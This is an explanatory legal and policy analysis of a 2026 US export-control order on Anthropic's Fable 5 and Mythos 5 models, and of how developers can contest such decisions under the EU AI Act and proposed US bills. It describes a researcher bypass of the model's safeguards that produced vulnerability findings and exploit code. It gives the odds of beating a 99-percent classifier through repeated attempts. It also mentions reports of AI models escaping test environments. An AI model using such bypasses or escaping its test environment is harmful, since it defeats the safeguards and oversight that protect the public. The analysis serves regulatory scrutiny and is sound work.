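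The Commerce Department lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June it let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5, and gave access to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list had over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models.

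### The government's reasons

The letter gave a legal ground but few facts. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the letter cited an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in certain countries would use or obtain the models. China and Russia are among those countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. According to CyberScoop, officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

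David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said on social media that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, contrasts this with Anthropic's claim that the bypass turned up only a few minor flaws. On 12 June Anthropic had received only verbal evidence and had 90 minutes to decide, and a company in that position might well decline to withdraw its newest product.

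In July a House committee questioned Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing office.

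Anthropic, however, says that CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already held that view on 12 June, its assessment doesn't explain the order well. CAISI may have tested the old safeguards only after the order, or officials may have given more weight to the NSA. Anthropic's post summarises CAISI's opinion in one sentence and gives no test results, so it doesn't settle the question.

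### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic argued that keeping Fable 5 away from attackers achieves little if they can get the same help elsewhere. It gave less capable models the tasks from Amazon's report. Many of these models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, at least eight in all, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

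This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome: it was valued at nearly $1 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, and its post does not report how many attempts each model needed. That number matters because a model that succeeds once in 50 tries is a poor substitute for one that succeeds on the first try.

Anthropic's description of the bypass also changed. On 12 June the company wrote about a demonstration that identified minor vulnerabilities, and on 30 June it acknowledged the exploit code too. It may have learned of the code between the two statements, but anyone who read only the first got a milder account.

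Outside specialists gave the argument some support. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, reviewed Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She writes in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that other frontier models would find the same bugs. Two days after the order, 54 security practitioners signed an open letter asking the government to lift it and to assess AI risks openly in future, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. More than 100 people eventually signed. The signatories called the models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. Signatories who use such models at work had a reason to want Fable 5 back, but they would also be among the first to suffer if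 attackers gained a powerful new tool.

The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, and a more determined attacker might have got more. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If a variant of the bypass could have reached those abilities, it would hardly matter that Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the examples in the report. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities. The NSA was reportedly more concerned, but without seeing its tests, outsiders can't tell whether it had found something worse or was only confirming that the bypass worked.

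Chevron could measure its stairs against a British Standard, but AI developers have no agreed standard for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone could discover it.

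The first criterion is the marginal-benefit argument in another form, and by Anthropic's account Amazon's bypass would score low on it. The criterion is sensible, but Anthropic is helping to write it after seeing the result.

### The new safeguard

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

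An attacker can try more than once, however. If the classifier stopped exactly 99 percent of attempts, and each attempt were independent, the chance of getting through at least once in *n* attempts would be:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If the classifier stops 99 percent of attempts, an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting through at least once in 69 attempts and a 63 percent chance in 100. If it stops 99.9 percent, the attacker needs about 693 attempts for a 50 percent chance, so "over 99 percent" covers very different levels of protection. This calculation probably overstates the danger, because Anthropic monitors for misuse and says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

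A more basic limitation is that the filter targets one known technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 still has the underlying ability and that the filter does not address undiscovered techniques.

The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses the technique and the classifier blocks one harmless request in 100. It would then block about 100 harmless requests for every attack it stopped. Moussouris objects that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of people who defend computer systems.

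When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit. By Anthropic's own tests, the new safeguard therefore does very little to prevent the harm described in Amazon's report. The safeguard makes more sense if the government feared that the technique could lead to worse harm, or wanted to see that Anthropic would fix a flaw when asked.

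### What moved the decision

The two letters that eased the order contain the most detail about Anthropic's commitments. In the first, Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols and releases. He had evaluated the "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

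*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the letter of 30 June gave three commitments as the reason for lifting the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The security journalist Baran (2026) writes in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that BIS had also updated its evaluation of the diversion risk.

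Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. It promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for testing, and share advance copies of its threat reports. It said some of this was a continuation of existing work.

Mythos 5 returned first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. A better filter on Fable 5 can't explain that. The government had approved Mythos 5's users by name, so control over who had access probably mattered more than safeguards at that stage.

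The evidence is strongest that the commitments contributed to the second step, because Lutnick cited them. The classifier probably helped too, since Anthropic developed it with the government during the talks. There is less evidence that the marginal-benefit argument worked. Anthropic made it on the first day, the controls lasted another 18 days, and Lutnick doesn't accept it in any of the published quotations from his letters. It could still have influenced the updated risk evaluation.

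This ranking is uncertain, because an official ending a controversial order has a reason to cite concessions instead of admitting a mistake. The government was also under pressure from a customer's lawsuit, filed on 23 June, and Rozenshtein thought it wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the US AI industry. The talks were private, and there is no comparison case in which a developer offered the same evidence without the commitments.

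The release still fell short of an outright win. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises, whereas a notice cancelled by a British tribunal no longer has any effect.

### Routes for a formal challenge

Anthropic's account describes negotiations rather than an appeal, though the regulations allowed one. Under *Part 756* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, anyone directly and adversely affected by one of the bureau's actions has 45 days to appeal, which gave Anthropic until 27 July.

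The appeal goes to the Under Secretary, who was then Kessler. His superior had signed the order, and Kessler later defended it to Congress. He could have delegated the case to another BIS official, but not to an independent judge. He could also have refused a hearing, and his decision would have been final.

An appeal still had some advantages. Anthropic could have submitted results from tests it ran after 12 June, as long as it did so within about 30 days of filing. The Under Secretary would have had to give written reasons, which might have revealed more than the original letter did. He could also have granted a stay.

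| | NRC order with immediate effect | Commerce Department's letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who hears the firm's challenge | A presiding officer, whose ruling for the firm needs the Commission's action | The Under Secretary or another BIS official |
| Time for a decision | Generally 15 days on immediate effect | "A reasonable time" |
| Stay | No | Yes, if the Under Secretary agrees |
| Ordinary court review of whether the decision was reasonable | Yes, usually with deference | No |

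Anthropic could instead have applied for export licences. That might have worked for a few foreign employees, but hardly for hundreds of millions of users whose nationality it didn't know. The Defense Department, one of the agencies that review licence applications, had also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

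The last row of the table follows from U.S. Code's *Sec. 4821* (2024), part of the Export Control Reform Act. This section exempts export control decisions from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, including those that let judges review whether an agency acted reasonably on the evidence. A firm can still try to argue that an order exceeds the agency's powers or violates the Constitution, but the Supreme Court warned in the Texas fuel-store case that claims that an agency exceeded its powers rarely succeed. If the order rests on classified information, the government may show that information to the judge but not to the firm.

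Anthropic's tests of weaker models would therefore have helped little in court. The legal argument that using a model over the internet is not an export would have helped more.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Past practice favours the challengers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The letter also applied to every foreign national, although the rule it cited concerns only military intelligence in particular countries.

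The government could reply that access to a model gives away more than it seems to, because someone who asks enough questions can use the answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because engineers can also, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the US does not count as an export under the rules.

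Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework plausible. The rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. This argument supports controlling dangerous answers better than it supports blocking the whole model, which also gives harmless ones. The government would have had to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

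The customer that sued, Legion LegalTech, had employees in Canada and asked a federal court to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on the order, so the government could use the same legal theory again.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

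Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It called for a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes the order's statement that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

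Critics on both the left and right say the administration then created such a requirement anyway. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls it de facto licensing. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, describes the letter as the preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed. It also objects that GPT-5.5 could do the same things and faced no controls.

The disclaimer is narrower than these critics imply, because it limits what one section of the executive order authorises and does not affect the Commerce Department's older export powers. The critics have a stronger case about the effect on other developers. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it previewed the model to a small group of trusted partners instead. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, according to a news report cited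 by the Center for American Progress. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. NRC licensees had made much the same complaint about that agency's optional requests.

US law does not generally require a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model, so this is not strictly licensing. Licensing might suit developers better in some respects. For example, Corley Bend's owner can demand a hearing on an NRC order, but OpenAI had received only a request, so it had no order to appeal. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders can't check whether it treats developers alike.

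There is a reasonable case for letting the government act first. One commentator, in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, gives officials the benefit of the doubt because they had urgent information from Amazon, a company with reason to favour Anthropic, and because the ban lasted less than three weeks. The calculation for the cracking dam above Corley Bend also supports acting first, if the possible harm was large enough.

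That argument justifies the first few days of the controls better than the rest, since an emergency order needs a prompt check by someone who didn't issue it. The Commerce Department took 18 days to lift the controls, not much longer than an NRC presiding officer would normally have to rule on an order's immediate effect. But the officials who had imposed the controls also decided whether to lift them. The lack of an independent check matters more because the Pentagon dispute led some critics to suspect retaliation. The request to OpenAI and the quick settlement suggest that the administration also had a wider concern about powerful models, though they don't rule out mixed motives.

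William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, doubts that the government can find a comfortable level of control. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that weak controls let adversaries obtain American technology, while strict ones cost US firms revenue and encourage buyers to find foreign alternatives. He also thinks that no technical fix is permanent, so a government will probably face the same decision over another bypass.

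Many critics accept that the government needs some power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic wants Congress to create that power by statute, with a process "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions subject to disclosure and court review, and sees two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Kessler expects more rules on the release of frontier models, but told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

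## Contesting a decision under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, developers don't need a licence to release a general-purpose AI model, but they have extra duties if the model presents "systemic risk", meaning it is capable enough to harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. They must assess and reduce the model's risks for as long as it exists, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

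The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which models belong in this class, and its AI Office enforces the duties. A developer may have to contest the classification first and later a demand to change or withdraw the model.

### The compute threshold

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model falls into the class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

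Engineers often estimate training compute like this:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text in the training data. Suppose a developer in Lyon plans a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

The model would be 20 percent over the threshold. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take only 9 × 10²⁴ operations and keep it below, but that might just postpone the problem. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explains how the Commission interprets the law, treats everything a developer does to a model after the first large training run as further development of the same model. If the Lyon developer released this version and later spent another 2 × 10²⁴ operations improving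 it, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the developer would take on new duties for a model already on the market.

### Arguing for an exception

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer can argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer has the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject the argument if the developer can't demonstrate this.

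Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the compute before the large training run begins and notify the Commission at that point if the estimate exceeds the Act's threshold. The Lyon developer may therefore have to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet. For this reason, the Commission accepts forecasts, including benchmark results predicted from smaller models. It also strongly advises developers to describe anything else that affects capabilities, such as the training data and the tools the model will use.

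The most promising argument is that the model will be well behind the best models, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Lyon developer might forecast that its model will translate well but be poor at programming and science. The argument gets harder to make the further a model is over the threshold, because the Commission takes the excess into account.

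Safeguards do not help at this stage. A filter like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 would count only towards the duty to reduce risks, which applies once the model is in the class. Anthropic's other argument, that rival models could do the same things, might even weaken its case, because a model that matches the most advanced ones still has high-impact capabilities.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also set a high standard for rebutting the presumption, requiring arguments "manifestly calling into question" the idea that the model has high-impact capabilities. The word "manifestly" appears in a similar provision of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, but not in Article 52, so a developer could argue that legislators deliberately left it out of the AI Act. The Commission could reply that Article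 52 already allows rebuttal only in exceptional cases. The guidelines are, by their own terms, not legally binding, and a court could reject their reading of Article 52.

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Carey (2025) argues that systemic risk is too vague to give developers legal certainty. Developers will find it hard to disprove a risk that nobody has defined precisely. The guidelines partly address this by letting developers argue about their models' capabilities, which they can measure. But the Commission has not said what score would be low enough, and it expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change over time.

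Before rejecting an argument, the Commission sends the developer a draft decision, hears its reply and gives it access to the file. The final decision must include reasons, but Article 52 sets no deadline for it. The developer has to comply with the extra duties while it waits. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end on the day it informs the developer.

### Reassessment after six months

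The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The criteria for designation, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data and the model's level of autonomy.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated on these criteria can ask for a reassessment under Article 52(5). It has to wait six months and then give "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, contains a similar test. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

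The Lyon developer can't use this route because Article 52(5) covers only designations under Article 52(4), and its model entered the class by exceeding the compute threshold. Under the guidelines, a developer also can't use Article 52(5) if the Commission designated its model because the developer had failed to notify the Commission.

Suppose the Lyon developer forecast a score of 80 percent on a programming benchmark, the Commission rejected its argument, and the finished model scores 55 percent. The developer now has much better evidence than before training, but Article 52 gives it no right to a second decision. It can only send the results to the AI Office and hope the decision is changed. The Commission can also raise the threshold for all developers, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

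The Commission can revisit its decision if a model scores higher than forecast. If it had accepted a forecast of 55 percent and the model scored 80, the developer would have to notify it again, and the Commission could reverse its decision. This power is sensible, because a developer could otherwise escape the duties with a low forecast. It is harder to see why a developer whose model scores below its forecast should have no equivalent right.

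A designated developer must wait six months before asking for reassessment, which is a long time in this field. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the median time between changes in the lead on its capabilities index was about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change three or four times during the wait.

However, a model that could help someone write malicious software in March can still do so in September, even if a better model has overtaken it. This is difficult for the Commission because whether capabilities count as high-impact depends on comparison with the most advanced models, which makes falling behind them a legitimate reason to leave the class. A three-month wait would fit the pace of the field better. It would not expose the Commission to endless reviews, because it can already decline to reassess.

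The phrase "arisen since" may be a bigger obstacle than the six-month wait. The guidelines describe a request as explaining why a model *no longer* presents systemic risk, which suggests something must have changed. Chevron's tests on its stairs might not qualify under that reading, because the steel had been strong all along and only the proof was new. A developer could argue that a new test result is itself a new reason. If it thinks the designation was wrong from the start, it should also consider going to court, where the time limit is much shorter than six months.

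### Evaluations by the Commission

Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model itself to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance if the documents it has requested are not enough. It first consults the AI Board, which represents the member states.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access that the European Commission can demand, which can include the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the computers that run it. Evaluators may get every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

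These powers make it harder for a developer to choose what the regulator sees, as the operator did at Davis-Besse. The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work. The developer then can't study the tests and train the model to pass them, but it also has no record of its own if it later wants to dispute the result.

A developer can object that an outside expert is not independent, for example because the expert recently worked for a competitor. The Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. An objection alone justifies ending an appointment only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the legal criteria.

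### Requests to change or withdraw a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the general duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk;
- a restriction on the model's availability, or its withdrawal or recall.

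These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. The condition about a serious concern applies only to measures that reduce a risk. Under a literal reading, the Commission would therefore need less evidence to take a model off the market than to require a new safeguard. A court would probably resist that reading, because EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate.

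Proportionality is also the developer's best way to argue about cost. Article 93 has no equivalent of the NRC's cost-benefit test, but the developer can argue that a cheaper measure would reduce the risk as much. If the Commission wants the Lyon model withdrawn because it helps with cyberattacks, the developer might show that blocking certain requests would be enough.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that no further action is needed. Anthropic's settlement with the US government followed a similar pattern, though Anthropic's promises did not become part of a formal decision under a published procedure.

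Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. It must normally give the firm at least ten working days to respond before acting. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the firm as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

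The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission must first make a "prima facie finding" of an infringement, meaning that the evidence available before a full investigation appears to show a breach. A developer might argue that the Commission lacks this power, because neither Article 93 nor the article on fines mentions interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out a fast procedure for doing so.

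### Fines

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover.

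The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late, so a developer that needs two months to repeat an evaluation should ask for an extension before the deadline.

A developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets the documents cited in those findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see a fuller version of the file, but they may not tell the developer what is in the confidential parts. Britain's special advocates work under a similar restriction, but here the developer has the advantage of choosing the outside experts and can pick people who understand its model. Neither the developer nor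 these experts have a right to see the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel.

Even if the developer wins at this stage, the Commission can reopen the case if the decision to close it relied on misleading information, if the developer breaks a binding commitment, or if the systemic risk from the model changes significantly.

### Going to the EU courts

The EU courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. A company normally starts in the General Court. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives it two months from notification of the decision to bring a case, and the court's rules add ten days.

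The court generally judges a decision on the facts and law at the time the Commission made it, a principle the Court of Justice stated in *France v Commission* (1979). Later improvements to the Lyon model would therefore not help, just as they would not help before a British tribunal. It is less clear whether a later test of the unchanged model would help. The test could show what the model was already capable of, but the Commission would object that nobody had given it the result. On technical questions, EU judges also tend to look for clear errors rather than repeat the Commission's assessment.

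The court has wider powers over fines. Article 101 lets it cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a developer that appeals against the amount may have to pay more.

An appeal does not suspend the decision. Under Article 278 of the treaty the court can order a suspension, but the developer has to show a plausible case and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. The court also weighs the interests on both sides. Lost revenue is rarely enough unless it threatens the company's survival.

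*Bytedance v Commission* (2024) shows how long even a fast-tracked court challenge can take. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its designation under the Digital Markets Act in the General Court in November 2023. In February 2024 the court's president refused to suspend the decision, and in July, after eight months, the court dismissed the case. At Epoch AI's median pace, the lead among AI models would change about five times in that period.

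| Stage | Time to respond | Evidence the developer can use | Do its duties wait? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute presumption | With the notification, due within two weeks | What it has at that point, including forecasts | No |
| Designation under Article 52(4) | From six months after the decision | Reasons that have arisen since the decision | No |
| Preliminary findings before a fine | At least 21 days | Anything it submits by the deadline | No, but the Commission can't yet impose the fine |
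| General Court | Two months and ten days | Mainly evidence about the facts at the time of the decision | Only if the court orders a suspension |

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. The AI Office had already spent a year discussing compliance with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the Commission plans to use formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient.

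The first formal requests for information followed within the month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered model safety and security, including independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

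In mid-September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) linked formal requests to incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments. The Commission was also building its own secure environments to test the most advanced models without relying only on developers' results. It was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this.

None of these accounts describes a designation, a fine or a restriction on a model, so they don't show how strictly the Commission applies the word "manifestly". Some disputes may also take longer to appear, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

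## Appeal provisions in the proposed US laws on frontier AI

When the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had no independent body to hear its case. On 23 July 2026, members of Congress introduced two bills that would give developers a written procedure for contesting such actions. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown after a serious incident. Neither bill had become law by late November.

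The FRONTIER Act has several pages on how a developer can contest an order. The AI Kill Switch Act has three short paragraphs.

### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would cover anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The biggest developers would have the most duties. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

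The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It could see unredacted records. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't keep an unfavorable report from the government. Each report would have to describe any significant limit on the verifier's access. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

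These terms are better than those of an evaluator who works inside an AI company by invitation. But the developer would still choose its verifier, and the bill has no rule against replacing one after a bad report. Although a verifier could lose its licence for missing a danger, it could also lose its client for finding too many.

A developer that disagrees with its verifier can't appeal. It has 14 days to describe what it will do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the planned response is enough. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, though later regulations could require corrective action. The developer can begin a formal contest only if the Secretary issues an order.

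### What the Secretary would have to find

Section 8 of the bill covers emergency orders. The Secretary would need to find that developing, releasing or internally using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is "foreseeable and material".
- A single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.
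- The model would contribute by helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

The bill quantifies the harm but not its probability. A cautious official might call both a 1-in-10,000 chance and a 1-in-10 chance of losing $1 billion material, although the expected loss is $100,000 in the first case and $100 million in the second.

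The word "imminent" may exclude few risks, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A model already on the market with a small chance of causing a disaster arguably presents such a risk now. A developer would reply that "imminent" must exclude some risks, and a court might agree. Congress could avoid the argument by specifying a probability or a time period.

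The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts and main reasons. If the Commerce Department has published relevant test methods, the Secretary must also apply them and attach the results. Both sides would then argue about the same test, as Chevron and the inspector could with the British Standard for steel. But the department could avoid the testing duty by publishing no methods.

### How long an order would last

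The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand. If the danger was too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing and give the developer that chance promptly afterwards.

The developer has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the application to decide. The provisional order lapses seven days after the decision or on day 45, whichever comes first, unless the Secretary makes it final.

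| Developer applies for a hearing on | Decision due by | Provisional order lapses by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | Day 31 | Day 38 |
| Day 5 | Day 35 | Day 42 |
| Day 8 | Day 38 | Day 45 |
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 45 |
| Never | No hearing | Day 45 |

Applying in the first week therefore makes the latest possible lapse date earlier. The Secretary also cannot issue a final order until he has decided the application. If nobody applies, he can issue one as soon as the ten days are over.

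If the Secretary never decides the application, the provisional order lapses on day 45 and he can no longer make it final. He can't issue another provisional order unless the facts are materially different. This protection is valuable because delay usually hurts the firm in such disputes.

A final order lasts 90 days, so a model could be off the market for 135 days before the first renewal. The order can be renewed any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

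### The hearing

The Secretary can conduct the hearing himself or appoint an officer to do it, so the developer has no right to a decision-maker from outside the department. However, he must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a phrase the bill doesn't define. At the NRC it means solid evidence but not necessarily a preponderance, and the department would probably argue for the same meaning.

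The developer would receive "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no stated exception for classified material. This would be a big change from the Fable 5 case, in which the government did not disclose its grounds. If a case relied on intelligence, the department would probably either argue that other secrecy laws still apply or use only evidence it was willing to disclose.

The developer might also miss evidence that would help its case, because it would have no clear right to see test results the Secretary did not rely on.

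### Asking for an order to be lifted

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the risk. The Secretary must rescind the order once the developer meets those conditions, or if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order.

This may be the most useful part of the bill for a developer. In June, nobody outside the talks could tell what would get the Fable 5 order lifted, but the bill would have required the order to include those conditions. Anthropic would also have had a right to have the order rescinded if Fable 5 no longer presented the risk, regardless of what the company promised about other models.

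A developer can apply for rescission at any time, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. A hearing can take twice as long, but it is the only stage at which the bill puts the burden of proof on the Secretary and gives the developer access to the evidence. A developer with good evidence on the first day should therefore request both rescission and a hearing.

If the Secretary refuses an application, he can summarily deny a later one unless it rests "in substantial part" on facts that are new or were "not reasonably available" before. Chevron's strength tests would probably have qualified, because nobody could have had the results on the day of the inspection. Article 52(5) of the EU AI Act is less clear on this point.

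The legal test is harder to meet for a developer that withholds results. If it runs ten tests, submits the best six and loses, it can't count on using the other four later. A developer that applies in a hurry faces a similar objection about tests it could have finished in time. It should list the tests still in progress in its first application, so that the Secretary can't easily claim later that their results were available.

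The order normally also covers models made by modifying the original, so the developer cannot avoid it by releasing a repaired version. The developer has to present the repair to the Secretary as new evidence.

### When a court could step in

No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a court might never review it. A Secretary with a weak case could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days without defending the decision before a judge. The bill makes an exception only for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the bill, violates the Constitution.

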